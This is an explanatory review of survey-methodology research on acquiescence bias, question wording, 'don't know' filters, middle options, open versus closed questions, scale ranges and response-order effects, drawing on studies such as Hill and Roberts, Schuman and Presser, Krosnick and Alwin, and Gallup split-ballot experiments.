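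Acquiescence also affected comparisons between political groups. If 10 percent of attentive people in each of two groups believe a rumor, but 5 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other agree with anything, then 14.5 percent of the first group and 28 percent of the second will agree with the rumor. Hill and Roberts found larger gaps among very conservative and very liberal people than among less ideological people, and for headlines that favored the respondent's own side. For the most widely reported fake stories of 2016, the link between people's politics and their beliefs was 45 percent weaker when the questions used the reversed versions.

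### The dispute over education

Hill and Roberts had also reported that people with less education acquiesced more, as survey researchers had believed since about 1960. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, traced this result to a coding error. The education scale had eight levels, but the survey firm Lucid had recorded 14 of the 2,055 American respondents as −3105, its code for "none of the above", and the analysis treated that number as a real amount of education. Everyone else was within a few points of each other, so the estimated effect of education was in practice a comparison between those 14 people and the rest of the sample.

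Hill and Roberts (2025) published a correction in January 2025. Without the false values, more educated people appeared to acquiesce more, reversing the original relationship. Hill and Roberts found this surprising and asked for further study, but maintained that their main conclusions stood. The results for ideology and age did not change substantively.

Cruz and colleagues suspected that the new result came from people who lie about themselves in paid online surveys. Few people have postgraduate degrees, so a small number of false claims can make up much of that group. Suppose a sample contains 100 people who really have such a degree and 400 who stopped at high school, and 30 careless respondents falsely join each group. They make up 23 percent of the postgraduate group and 7 percent of the high school group. If careless people also tend to click "true", the postgraduates will seem to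 acquiesce the most.

In August 2025 Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,193 people on the original platform, now owned by Cint, and 3,036 people on Bovitz's higher-quality panel. On the Bovitz panel, they could check each person's stated education against the company's records. The gap between versions again grew with education on the original platform, but not on the Bovitz panel. The average gap was 14.7 points in the 2020 data, 11.7 in the Cint replication and 4.9 on the Bovitz panel.

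Cruz and colleagues also tested two other explanations. The first was that educated people might defer to the researcher when they half remember an old controversy, so the team added claims from the 2024 campaign that respondents would remember better. One was that the city manager of Springfield, Ohio, had confirmed credible reports of people eating pets. On Cint, people who claimed a postgraduate degree showed a gap of nearly 25 points on this question, while on the Bovitz panel no education group showed a significant gap. The second explanation was that educated people might be less willing to answer "not sure", but the Bovitz panel showed no link with education whether or not the survey offered that option.

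Questions designed to catch inattentive respondents did not solve the problem. On Cint, the link with education was weaker but still present among people who passed all of them.

So neither claim about education holds. The finding that less educated people acquiesce more came from the coding error, and the opposite finding probably came from false and careless answers. The Bovitz result showed no relationship in either direction, so it doesn't restore the older view. But it comes from an online panel answering questions about campaign news, whereas the General Social Survey's much larger gap among people with little schooling came from face-to-face interviews about women in politics.

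The evidence for acquiescence still holds, because the 4.9-point gap on the Bovitz panel is about ten times its standard error. But the larger figures from the Lucid survey, including the 64 and 22 percent, are probably too high for the general public. The finding about ideology is less secure than the correction makes it sound. It did not depend on the coding error, but very conservative and very liberal people are also small groups in the Lucid sample, and false claims could distort those groups in the same way. Cruz and colleagues mainly report results on education and political knowledge, and they do not retest ideology.

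### Why people agree

Saris and colleagues describe three explanations of acquiescence and find some evidence for each. Some people may be agreeable by temperament and say yes to avoid friction. Others may assume that the researcher believes the statement and defer to someone of higher status. The third explanation is satisficing, or settling for the first acceptable answer. People tend to look first for reasons a claim might be true, so a respondent who satisfices will usually stop at "agree". The Bovitz comparison also suggests a simpler cause, that some people click "true" without reading the statement.

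Hill and Roberts found gaps ranging from almost nothing to more than 40 points across topics within one sample. This fits better with people agreeing when they lack the knowledge to answer than with temperament as the main cause, which should produce similar gaps on every topic. Payments also failed to remove the bias. This fits too, since people who are paid may try harder but still not know how large a budget cut was.

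Inattention explains why the gap was more than twice as large on Cint as on the Bovitz panel for the same questions in the same month. It can't easily explain the NORC result, and some of the remaining 5 points on the Bovitz panel may come from attentive people who didn't know the answer. Better recruitment and screening would reduce inattention, but they would not help a careful respondent who has never heard of the event.

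### Asking about the matter directly

Saris and colleagues recommend asking directly about the subject rather than asking people to agree with a statement. A survey can ask people whether their health is excellent, very good, good, fair or bad, instead of asking whether they agree that it is excellent. The researchers call these questions *item-specific*, because the answers describe the subject of the question.

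Such questions also avoid the ambiguity of "disagree". A person may disagree with "I am generally a happy person" because she is unhappy, because she is neither happy nor unhappy, or because she is always happy and finds "generally" too weak. "Strongly disagree" is also ambiguous, since some people use it to mean that the statement is far from their position, and others to mean that they are sure of their answer.

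An agree-disagree question also takes more work to answer than a direct question. Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers*, describe how people respond to the statement that medical researchers work very hard to keep participants safe. A respondent who thinks they work "pretty hard" must compare that with "very hard", decide whether it is close enough to count as agreement, and then choose how strongly to agree. If the question asks how hard researchers work, she only has to pick the nearest option.

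To test whether this produces better answers, Saris and colleagues used experiments in the European Social Survey, a set of face-to-face surveys across Europe. They asked random groups about the same opinions in different formats. One set of questions asked whether people agreed that doctors usually discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, another whether they agreed that doctors rarely do, and a third how often doctors do, from never to always. A person's answers about one opinion should be similar across formats, and answers about different opinions should not be similar just because they share a format. A statistical model can use the correlations between answers to separate variation due to the opinion, the format and random noise. Agree-disagree questions produced answers of much lower quality than item-specific questions. *The Choice of Response Scales*, the Sociometric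 Research Foundation's summary of these experiments, adds that the result held in most of the countries and that offering more than five levels of agreement did not improve the answers.

Dykema and colleagues review later comparisons, which have mixed results. Experiments in Mexico and Colombia found the same advantage for item-specific questions. But Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, analyzed an American election survey that had asked about political efficacy, the belief that ordinary people can influence politics, in both formats. They found no difference in reliability or validity, even among the respondents most prone to acquiescence. Dykema and colleagues also ran their own experiment on trust in medical researchers, but it is weak evidence because it divided 64 people between two versions. The agree-disagree version had higher reliability, and validity did not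 differ. The item-specific version also made people more likely to choose the last option on some questions.

Higher reliability is a doubtful advantage of agree-disagree questions, since a person who agrees with everything answers very consistently. Dykema and colleagues also review a study of questions about Facebook, in which Kuru and Pasek removed the part of the answers that came from the format. The estimated reliability then fell for the agree-disagree questions but not for the item-specific ones.

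Item-specific questions work best for amounts, such as how often or how hard. The claim that Obama was born abroad doesn't involve an amount, so a researcher who wants to avoid asking for agreement has to offer an alternative claim. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, did this in 2020 by showing people two opposite statements, asking which was more likely to be true, and then asking how confident they were. Cruz and colleagues prefer this to asking for agreement. So do Hill and Roberts, though they note that the survey always gave the two statements in the same order.

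Researchers can also ask people to choose from a list of rival claims, but the answers then depend on which claims are on the list. When Hill and Roberts asked which of three measures was part of Obama's 2010 health care law, 18 percent chose "death panels" with the power to deny care, compared with a corrected estimate of 28 percent from the true-or-false versions. About a fifth of the people who had said the death panels were real in the original true-or-false question now chose another false option, a ban on private insurance. For the claim that Obama was born abroad, the list gave the higher figure, 33 percent compared with 26. Without an independent measure of what people believed, Hill and Roberts could not tell which format was more accurate.

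## Reasons, opposing arguments and "don't know": what a question mentions or omits

A researcher who replaces an agree-disagree statement with a list of rival claims has to decide which claims to list. Question writers also have to decide whether to give a reason for one side, name the opposing position, or offer "don't know" or a middle option. Schuman and Presser tested most of these decisions in the 1970s. In their experiments and later ones, such changes have shifted answers by as little as less than one point and as much as almost 50. The size of the shift seems to depend largely on whether the change brings up something that people would not have thought of while answering.

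### Adding a reason for one side

People who hear a question about trade with other countries may think of jobs, prices, foreign policy or a closed factory in their town. Each is a consideration, meaning a reason or feeling that comes to mind and counts for or against an answer. A sentence placed before the question can bring one of them to mind. In *Through a Glass and Darkly*, Hiscox compared people who heard a trade question by itself with people who first heard an introduction linking trade to possible job losses. The second group was 17 percent less likely to favor more trade. Job losses are a familiar objection to trade, so the introduction probably reminded most people of something they already knew, though some may also have taken it as a hint of what the researcher thought.

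Some added reasons have no effect. Mader and Schoen (2013) asked Germans about a possible deployment of their army in Libya. Support rose substantially when the question stressed the humanitarian purpose, but did not change when it mentioned the danger of fighting. Perhaps people already think of fighting when asked about sending soldiers abroad, but don't think of the humanitarian purpose unless the question mentions it. The increase was largest among people on the political left and people who wanted an active German foreign policy, which suggests that a reason works best on those who already give it some weight.

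Results were also mixed in a 1989 pilot study for the American National Election Studies. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, varied how questions on four issues presented the arguments, and the pattern of support changed on two.

Adding a reason to a question is different from adding a condition. According to the blog post *War, Public Opinion, and the Use of Opinion Polls*, private polls for the Nixon White House in April 1971 found that 62 percent of Americans favored a bill requiring the president to withdraw all troops from Vietnam by the end of the year. Support for withdrawal was 39 percent "even if it meant defeat" and 27 percent even if it meant a Communist takeover of South Vietnam. These figures are secondhand, and if the same people heard the questions one after another, the contrast may have widened the gap.

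But even a clean split ballot would not make the 62 and the 27 percent contradictory, because the word "if" changes the proposal. Someone who expects South Vietnam to survive can favor withdrawal and still oppose a withdrawal that would end in a takeover. If everyone answered consistently, 35 percent of the public held that position. It would be a mistake to report the 27 percent as support for withdrawal, or the 62 percent as support for withdrawal whatever the consequences.

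### Naming the other side

Kalton and Schuman distinguish three ways of treating the opposing view. A question can leave it out ("Do you favor X?"), acknowledge it with a token phrase ("Do you favor or oppose X?"), or state a substantive alternative ("Do you favor X or Y?").

Adding a short phrase to a question can change the answers. Schuman and Presser asked some respondents whether, if there was a serious fuel shortage that winter, there should be a law requiring people to lower the heat in their homes. They asked others the same question followed by "or do you oppose such a law?" Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced Attitude Questions*, report that 38.3 percent supported the law without the extra words and 29.4 percent with them. The phrase gives no information about heating or fuel, but it makes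 "no" as easy to say as "yes", so the 9-point difference may be partly due to acquiescence.

That shift is larger than usual. Kalton and Schuman concluded from earlier experiments that a token phrase generally makes only a small difference. Narayan and Krosnick later pooled a series of experiments and found that balancing a question significantly reduced support for the side the unbalanced version emphasized. Both conclusions can be right, because pooling can detect an effect too small to show up reliably in one poll.

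Stanley Payne argued in 1951 that a bare "or not" might be too little, and that question writers should spell out the negative side in detail. Several experiments have since given his advice little support. In two by Schuman and Presser, interviewers asked some respondents whether marijuana should be legal "or not". For others, they described people who held each view and asked which the respondent favored. The answers did not differ significantly. Hedges, a British researcher, asked some people whether they got enough physical exercise "or not", and others whether they got enough or too little. In the first group 73 percent said "enough", and in the second 72 percent did.

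Shaeffer and colleagues added two experiments in national telephone polls by ABC News in 2002, both about whether the government was doing enough to protect Americans' rights during the war on terrorism. Interviewers asked some respondents whether it "is or is not doing enough" and read others both positions as complete clauses. In June, 67.4 percent of those who heard the short version and 66.5 percent of those who heard the long one said it was doing enough. In December the figures were 64.2 and 63.6 percent. The pooled difference is about 0.7 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the polls rule out a large effect but not a shift of 3 or 4 points.

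Shaeffer and colleagues also checked which version better predicted answers to related questions, since better prediction suggests that a version measures opinion with less noise. The December poll had eight suitable questions, such as whether President Bush had made the country safer. The long version was the better predictor for five of them and the short version for three, which is close to chance. Only one of the eight differences was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that writers can use the short version to save words, though they had tested only one question and called for more testing.

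Neither version in these polls contained an argument. Adding a counterargument is a much bigger change, and Kalton and Schuman write that experiments with a substantive alternative have often, but not always, found large differences. Hedges objected that such an alternative may introduce a new issue. Suppose a pollster asks whether there should be a law on home heating, or whether people should be free to decide how warm to keep their own homes. Respondents have to weigh freedom against saving fuel, and some would not otherwise have thought of freedom. Their answers may differ from answers to a question that mentions only the law, without either version being wrong.

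There is little sign that including both sides' arguments in a question draws out more settled opinions. In the 1989 pilot study, Kinder and Nelson (1990), in *Empirical Investigations of Opinion Frames and Survey Responses*, compared questions that referred to the rival arguments of political leaders with "stripped" versions that did not. The arguments helped people to express an opinion, but the opinions were generally no more extreme or stable, no more rooted in the attitudes one would expect to lie behind them, and no more influential on people's political evaluations. Zaller also examined stability and found only modest support for the idea that including the arguments increases it.

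Some questionnaires name both sides without arguing for either. *Optimizing Survey Questionnaire Design* (2009) reproduces a 2004 question from the American National Election Studies, which tells respondents that some people want to spend much less on defense and others much more. It asks them to place themselves on a seven-point scale between the two, "or haven't you thought much about this?" The scale has a midpoint, and the final phrase lets people say they have no opinion.

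### Offering "don't know"

Interviewers often record "don't know" only when a respondent volunteers it, which may pressure people to choose a side. Schuman and Presser tested this with two proposed laws so obscure that few respondents, if any, could have known about them. According to Kalton and Schuman, 30 percent expressed an opinion anyway. When the question included a "no opinion" choice, 10 percent or fewer did. The political scientist George Bishop and colleagues reported similar findings in 1980 with an issue they had made up.

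These respondents may have been reporting real attitudes, though not toward the law they were asked about. A question about a law implies that the law exists, and a respondent can guess from its name what it would do, or answer from her general view of government.

A no-opinion filter explicitly offers people the option of saying they have no opinion. The researcher can include this option among the answers or begin with a separate question, such as "Do you have an opinion on this?" The separate question screens out more people. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, the separate question typically raised the share of people saying they had no opinion by 20 to 25 points, compared with a question that made no such offer. Bishop's group generally found increases of the same size, but a much smaller one for a very familiar topic and a much larger one for an unfamiliar topic. The filter's wording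 also matters. Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response Alternatives*, note that more people drop out when interviewers ask whether they "have thought enough about the issue" to have an opinion.

Whether filters improve the data is still debated, as van de Maat (2019) notes in *Public opinion without opinions*. Supporters argue that filters remove answers that don't reflect a real opinion, and the obscure laws are good evidence that people give such answers. Opponents argue that "don't know" is an easy way out for people who could answer if they tried, which would make choosing it a form of satisficing. Shaeffer and colleagues cite four studies in which respondents were more likely to choose an offered "don't know" later in a questionnaire, which suggests fatigue, since people don't lose their opinions during an interview.

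A filter may also discourage people from answering. In experiments that Hippler and Schwarz published in 1989, people who heard a strongly worded filter expected difficult questions that they might not know enough to answer. In one experiment, interviewers then asked the general opinion question of those who had said they had no opinion, and all of them answered it. Schwarz and Hippler take this as a sign that filters lead to underreporting of opinions. But the questions about obscure laws show that many people will answer a question on a subject they know nothing about, so the follow-up answers may not reflect real opinions either.

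A better test is to drop the "don't know" answers and compare the remaining opinions under the two versions. Suppose a filter removes a share F of the sample, that a share p of the people with opinions favor a policy, and that a share f of the others would say they favor it if pressed. Then

share in favor without a filter = (1 − F)p + Ff
share in favor with a filter = p

The two are equal only if f = p, meaning that the people whom the filter removes would have divided in the same way as everyone else. Schuman and Presser found that in most cases the filter made no significant difference to these percentages, but this is weak evidence against random guessing because the effect of guessing would be hard to detect. Suppose 70 percent of people with opinions favor the policy, and the filter removes 22.5 percent of the sample, who would otherwise have split evenly. Support is then 65.5 percent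 without the filter and 70 percent with it. An experiment with 750 people per version would fail to detect a gap of that size more often than not.

Relations between answers were less stable than the percentages. A filter had little effect on how opinions varied with background characteristics such as education, but in certain cases it changed how strongly two opinions were related. The relation was stronger with the filter in one case and weaker in another. Removing random guesses should strengthen a relation. But if people without a specific opinion answer both questions from the same general outlook, their answers would tend to match, and removing them could weaken the relation. The same filter may therefore remove noise from one pair of questions and a real but vague attitude from another.

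Questions of fact allow a more direct check, because some answers are correct. When m options are available and people guess at random, one guess in m is right, so there is one lucky answer for every m − 1 wrong ones. If C percent answer correctly and W percent answer wrongly, the usual correction is

share who know = C − W/(m − 1)

Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap*, cite an experiment on political knowledge in which this correction lowered the score from 60.7 to 47.1 percent, so more than a fifth of the right answers were probably lucky guesses. But the formula assumes that people guess at random, and on political facts they may guess whatever suits their party.

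Shen and colleagues tested that possibility in 2017 by asking participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, about nine disputed facts, such as where President Obama was born and whether global warming is happening. In a version that copied common features of commercial polls and had no "don't know" option, people were 35 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their party. The gap fell to 21 points in a version that offered "don't know", assured people that it was fine not to know, and asked them not to guess or look anything up.

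The result bears on whether "don't know" hides knowledge. If the option mainly gave well-informed but unsure people a way out, correct answers should have become rarer on all kinds of questions. In the study's regression, correct answers that suited a person's party became about 17 points less common, while correct answers that didn't suit it were as common as before, as one would expect if the option mostly removed partisan guesses. However, the new version added both the option and the instructions, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Researchers who think "don't know" does hide knowledge argue that some kinds of people are more reluctant than others to claim knowledge they have, and that an average over all respondents could conceal this.

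Shen and colleagues cite an analysis of 180 media polls, fewer than 9 percent of which offered "don't know" or "not sure". They also asked people how confident they were and counted only confident correct answers as knowledge, which cut the partisan gap by a further half.

Schuman thinks it is a mistake to look for the true number of people without an opinion. In Schuman (2012), *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"*, he writes that the "don't know" share depends on how far the question encourages or discourages that answer. If he wanted to predict a referendum on bike lanes, he would word the poll question like the referendum question, and whether he offered "don't know" would depend partly on that wording.

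### Offering a middle position

A person's opinion can also lie between the two sides. When interviewers accept a middle answer only if the respondent volunteers it, few people give one. Kalton and Schuman report that offering it raised the share of respondents who chose it by 10 to 20 percentage points in a set of experiments by Presser and Schuman, and by 15 to 49 points in Kalton's own.

A middle option's effect on the balance between the two sides depends on how many people it draws from each. Suppose that 60 percent favor a policy and 40 percent oppose it, and a middle option then attracts 20 percent. If it draws from both sides in proportion to their size, 48 percent remain in favor and 32 percent against, so supporters are still 60 percent of those who take a side. If 16 of the 20 points come from supporters, the result is 44 to 36, and their share falls to 55 percent. Presser and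 Schuman found that people moved to the middle in proportion, which would let a pollster ignore the issue when reporting which side is ahead. But this did not hold in two of the three comparable experiments by Kalton and his colleagues, and a middle option changed the conclusions in a series of studies Bishop published in 1987.

Schwarz and Hippler note that offering a middle option also tends to reduce "don't know" answers. Some people who say they don't know may therefore have a neutral opinion and no other way to express it. The middle option may also be just another comfortable answer for people who would rather not choose.

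### Listing the answers

An open question lets respondents answer in their own words, while a closed question gives them a list. Schuman and Presser compared the two by asking what people would most prefer in a job. In the closed version, 59.1 percent of respondents chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment from a card with five options. In the open version, according to Kalton and Schuman, only 21.3 percent gave an answer that coders could put in the nearest category, stimulating work. Chances for advancement fell from 17.2 percent in the closed version to 1.8 percent in the open one. The percentages for high income and for no danger of being fired were almost the same in both versions.

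The card's five options also left out nearly 60 percent of the open answers. Many people said they wanted pleasant or enjoyable work, good conditions, or simply to like their job. Yet all but 1 percent of the people given the card chose something on it.

The first list might simply have been poor, so Schuman and Presser wrote a new one from the open answers and ran two more experiments. Even the new options covered only 58 percent of the answers to the open version, and the percentages for the shared categories still differed between the two versions.

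The format also affected comparisons between groups. On the original card, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement, but the open answers showed no such difference. With the revised list, people with more education were less likely to choose job security, but the open answers showed no clear relation between education and job security. These results contradict a common assumption among researchers, known as form-resistant correlation, that wording changes how many people give an answer but not how the answer relates to their other characteristics.

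A list of possible answers probably changes responses in at least two ways. It reminds people of things they would have forgotten. A respondent who is asked an open question about the most important problem facing the country may not think of one she considers serious, but a list may include it. A list also shows her what kind of answer the researcher wants. If she is asked an open question about what she wants in a job, she may leave out pay because everybody wants to be paid. If "high income" is on the list, she can see that it is worth mentioning.

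Whether open or closed questions are better depends on the purpose. Schwarz and Hippler recommend open questions for finding out what is on people's minds and closed ones for comparing the importance of a large set of issues. Schuman and Presser offered indirect evidence that a closed question with a properly constructed list is sometimes more valid than an open one. They also warned, as quoted in a book review published by Rosenfeld Media, that researchers still need open questions when events are moving fast, since a fixed list can miss a new concern.

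### Lists of numbers

When the options are amounts, people can also learn something from the range offered. In 1985 Schwarz and colleagues published an experiment in which 132 people reported how much television they watched each day. Some chose from a scale that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the others from a scale that ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". On the low scale, 16.2 percent reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5 percent on the high scale.

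Both scales had a boundary at two and a half hours, so mismatched categories don't explain the gap. The gap is nearly three times its standard error, but the estimate is imprecise because the sample was so small. The 95 percent interval runs from about 7 to 36 points.

Schwarz and Hippler explain the effect in terms of memory. People don't remember each evening of television separately, so they estimate how much they watch instead of counting, and they use the scale as a guide. They assume that the researcher knows how much people watch and has put the typical amount in the middle. Someone who thinks of herself as an average viewer will then choose a middle option on either scale. Consistent with this account, the effect was stronger when people reported on somebody else's behavior, which they know less well, and it disappeared when they could look through a program guide before answering.

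The scale also affected later answers, in the opposite direction. People with the low scale reported less television, but their answers tended to fall near the top of the scale, which suggested to them that they watched more than most people. They later described television as a larger part of their leisure time than people with the high scale did. In a second experiment, people with the low scale were less satisfied with the variety of things they did in their free time.

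Experts make the same inference. Experienced physicians were more likely to consider a symptom occurring "twice a week" serious when the patient had reported it on a low-frequency scale, where twice a week looks like a lot.

The numbers on a scale can change how people interpret the words beside them. Schwarz and colleagues asked a representative sample of German adults how successful they had been in life, using an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34 percent chose one of the lowest six points. When it ran from −5 to 5, 13 percent did. Follow-up experiments showed that people took "not at all successful" to mean an absence of success when it stood beside a 0, and outright failure when it stood beside a −5.

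### Why people rarely supply what is missing

Schwarz and Hippler trace these effects to the rules of ordinary conversation, which the philosopher Paul Grice described. Speakers are supposed to say what is relevant and no more than the listener needs. Respondents apply the same rules to a questionnaire. They assume that the researcher mentioned job losses because jobs matter to the question, that a law mentioned in a question exists, and that the researcher had a reason to end a scale at two and a half hours.

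These rules also help explain why some wording changes have no effect on answers. A listener learns little from "or do you think it is not doing enough" when she has already heard "is or is not", and a German voter may not need to be told that soldiers face danger. However, this explanation was made after the results were known. To predict the effect of a wording change, a researcher would first have to find out what people think of without it.

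A respondent can consider and reject a reason that she hears, but she can't react to a missing one unless she notices the omission, and then she may conclude that the researcher considers that reason irrelevant. When a question offers a list, an "other" option lets people add what the researcher forgot, but Schwarz and Hippler report that respondents rarely use it and that opinions missing from a list are unlikely to appear in the answers at all.

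## The order of the answers

Experiments have found that some options gain from coming first in a list, which is called a primacy effect, and others gain from coming last, which is called a recency effect. The oil question produced a recency effect, since more people chose "plenty" when the interviewer read it last. People who read a long list for themselves usually favor options near the top. Many other experiments found no order effect. In 1987 Krosnick and Alwin noted that nobody had yet proposed a psychological theory of these effects, and they offered one in which the same habit produces both primacy and recency.

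### Why readers favor the first option and listeners the last

Weak satisficing is the habit of considering options one at a time, looking for reasons to choose each, and stopping at the first acceptable one. An option therefore has an advantage if a person considers it first, and which option she considers first depends on whether she reads or hears the list.

A respondent who reads a printed card normally starts at the top, which favors the early options. She thinks of reasons why the first option would be a good answer, and if she finds some, she may look no further. If she reads on, she considers the later options less carefully because her thoughts about the early ones compete for her attention. She may also use the early options as the standard for judging the rest.

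In a telephone survey, the interviewer sets the pace. The respondent starts to think about the first option, but the interviewer interrupts her by reading the second, and so on through the list. She has time to think only after the last option, which is also the one freshest in her mind. She looks for reasons in its favor, finds some, and chooses it.

Schwarz and Hippler doubt that order effects arise mainly because people forget part of the list. In memory experiments, people who recall a list immediately do best on the last items, and they do best on the early items only after a delay. Survey respondents answer immediately, so forgetting should produce recency almost everywhere. But long lists have typically produced primacy, usually when the options were on cards that respondents could keep looking at, so they had nothing to remember. Order also affects questions with only two or three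 options, which most people can keep in mind. Forgetting may still add to recency when people hear the options.

### When an option calls up objections

Schwarz and Hippler treat each option as a short persuasive argument. Thinking about a plausible option mostly brings up reasons to agree, but thinking about an implausible one brings up objections. The position that gets the most thought, which is first on a card or last in a telephone question, should therefore increase support for a plausible option and reduce it for an implausible one.

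A simple model shows when each happens. Suppose that a question has two options and that a share s of respondents satisfice. They consider one option first, choose it if it is acceptable, and otherwise take the other one. Everyone else gives the same answer in either order. Among the satisficers, a share b would find both options acceptable and a share n would find neither acceptable. Then

shift toward the option considered first = s(b − n)

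A satisficer who finds only one option acceptable chooses it in either order. One who finds both acceptable chooses the first she considers, and one who finds neither acceptable rejects the first and is left with the second. If 40 percent of respondents are satisficers, and 30 percent of those find both options acceptable while 10 percent find neither acceptable, an option gains 8 points from being considered first. If 10 percent find both acceptable and 30 percent find neither acceptable, it loses 8 points. If both shares are 20 percent, the shift is zero, although 16 percent of the sample would have given a different answer in the other order.

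Order effects can cancel out across political groups in the same way. When a liberal option comes first on a card, it should gain support among liberals, who think of reasons to agree, and lose support among conservatives, who think of objections. The whole sample may then show no effect.

The evidence for this account comes mainly from new analyses of old split ballots, which the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organization, had run in large numbers since the early 1960s. Plausible options were chosen more often when they came early in a list that people read or late in a list that they heard. The evidence on objections is more preliminary, because the analysts had to infer from respondents' attitudes which options the respondents would find plausible. The analyses also used different questions for the written and spoken lists, and Schwarz and Hippler call for experiments that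 use the same questions for both.

Order can also matter because people compare an option with the ones listed before it. In 1970 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann reported an experiment in which people picked typically German foods from a list. They were more likely to pick noodles or potatoes when rice came first, apparently because noodles and potatoes seem more German by comparison. A researcher who reversed such a list might mistake the effect of rice on potatoes for a recency effect.

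### Thirteen qualities on a card

Krosnick and Alwin tested their theory of order effects with the same 13 qualities in a child that they had used to study satisficing. In the 1984 General Social Survey, respondents picked the three most desirable qualities from a card instead of rating each one. Two-thirds saw a standard order that began with good manners and ended with being a good student, and the others saw the reverse. The analysis covered 1,351 people who had answered for all 13 qualities.

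The table gives the percentage who put each quality among the top three, for the qualities at the two ends of the card.

| Quality | Place on standard card | Standard order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1 | 26.4 | 10.1 |
| Tries hard to succeed | 2 | 19.1 | 14.6 |
| Honest | 3 | 65.7 | 48.4 |
| Considerate of others | 11 | 24.9 | 39.5 |
| Interested in how and why things happen | 12 | 17.9 | 24.9 |
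| Good student | 13 | 6.5 | 16.4 |

All six qualities did better near the top of the card, by between 4.5 and 17.3 points. Most qualities in the middle were chosen about as often in either order, as expected, since reversing the card hardly changed their position. Honesty was the most popular choice in both orders, and good sense and sound judgment came second. But good manners fell from fifth place to eleventh when the order was reversed, and being considerate rose from sixth to third. The order therefore didn't change which quality Americans appeared to value most in a child, but it did change how much they appeared to care about manners.

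Respondents then picked the three least important qualities, and order made almost no difference to these choices. Krosnick and Alwin suggest that by this point people knew the list better and had fewer qualities left to choose from.

Krosnick and Alwin also expected the effect to be stronger among people who find this kind of choice harder. They compared a "less sophisticated" group, who had no more than a high school education and a low score on a ten-word vocabulary test, with a "more sophisticated" group, who had been to college and scored high. Order significantly affected all six qualities at the ends of the card in the less sophisticated group, but only one in the more sophisticated group. Part of this contrast comes from the groups' different sizes. The effect was substantially larger in the less sophisticated group for four of the six qualities. For the other two, it was larger in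 the more sophisticated group, but by a smaller margin.

The sample was not divided perfectly at random, and the people who saw the standard order were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the order effect look smaller than it was. Better-educated people tend to put less weight on good manners, for example, which would have lowered its share on the card that listed it first.

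The experiment also tested the hypothesis of form-resistant correlation, with mixed results. In both orders, the answers reflected one underlying contrast, between valuing self-direction in children and valuing conformity, and each quality was related to it in the same way. But the correlation between conformity and income was −0.27 with the standard card and −0.46 with the reversed one. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Krosnick and Alwin found it hard to interpret.

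### Gallup's telephone experiments

Most polls ask about two options, and for many years pollsters read them aloud. Holbrook and colleagues pooled 548 Gallup experiments from 149 telephone surveys. Nearly half of the experiments were about elections or the scandals around President Clinton. In 19.2 percent of the experiments, respondents chose an option significantly more often when it was read last, and in another 42.7 percent the increase was not significant. The option read first had a nonsignificant advantage in 35.2 percent and a significant one in only 1.8 percent. Chance alone would produce a few significant results in each direction, so the 1.8 percent is not evidence of a real advantage for the first option in telephone surveys.

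The gain averaged 2.19 points but varied widely by education. It was 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.62 among those who had, and 0.57 among people with at least some college. The difference between the first two groups was not significant, but both differed clearly from the college group.

Age made no difference, although an earlier analysis of Schuman and Presser's experiments had found larger order effects among older people. Holbrook and colleagues think education may have caused that earlier result, because older Americans in the 1970s had much less schooling than younger ones. By the late 1990s, the link between age and schooling had weakened.

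The recency effect was larger for more difficult questions. The researchers rated difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the number of sentences in a question and the length of its sentences and words. Each increase of 0.1 added about 1.8 points to the effect. Difficulty mattered a great deal among people without any college education but hardly at all among those with some, as the theory of satisficing predicts. The effect was 1.9 points larger when the options were complete sentences than when they were single words. It seemed slightly smaller for options that excluded each other, such as "friendly" or "not friendly", than for pairs such as "trustworthy" or "dangerous", which give the respondent two ideas to consider.

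The recency effect also grew by about 0.03 points for each question asked earlier in the interview, or roughly one point after 30 questions. Together, these features explained 17 percent of the variation between experiments. Some of the rest is sampling noise, because a shift measured on about 850 people has a standard error of around 3.4 points. But a pollster who knows a question's length, format and place in the interview can't predict its order effect with any precision.

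Bishop and Smith (2001) analyzed split ballots from Gallup's early years that had also offered two options aloud. According to Holbrook and colleagues, Bishop and Smith too found stronger order effects for longer questions, longer options and more difficult language, but no effect of the number of earlier questions. The early interviews had no more than 20 questions before the one tested, while some of the later ones had nearly 80. When Holbrook and colleagues kept only the 285 experiments with 20 or fewer earlier questions, the number of earlier questions had no effect in their data either. Fatigue therefore seems to matter only in long interviews.

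McClendon (1991), in *Acquiescence and Recency Response-Order Effects in Interview Surveys*, also ran telephone experiments and found extensive evidence of both acquiescence and recency. The questions were about lawyers, self-esteem and anomia, a feeling that society has lost its rules and purpose.

### When the question sounds finished too early

If recency effects occur because listeners can think only after the last option, they should weaken when listeners have a chance to think earlier. Some questions unintentionally give them that chance. For example, "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" sounds complete after the first sentence, so a respondent may think of an answer, such as that Clinton is not very bright, before she hears any options. If she is satisficing, she may then accept the first option that roughly matches her answer, which favors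 the option read first and works against the usual recency effect.

Holbrook and colleagues compared questions that sound complete before the options are read with ones that begin "Which of the following", which make people wait for the options. The recency effect was 1.54 points smaller for the questions that sounded complete early. The difference was 4.45 points among people who had not finished high school, and there was practically no difference among people with some college.

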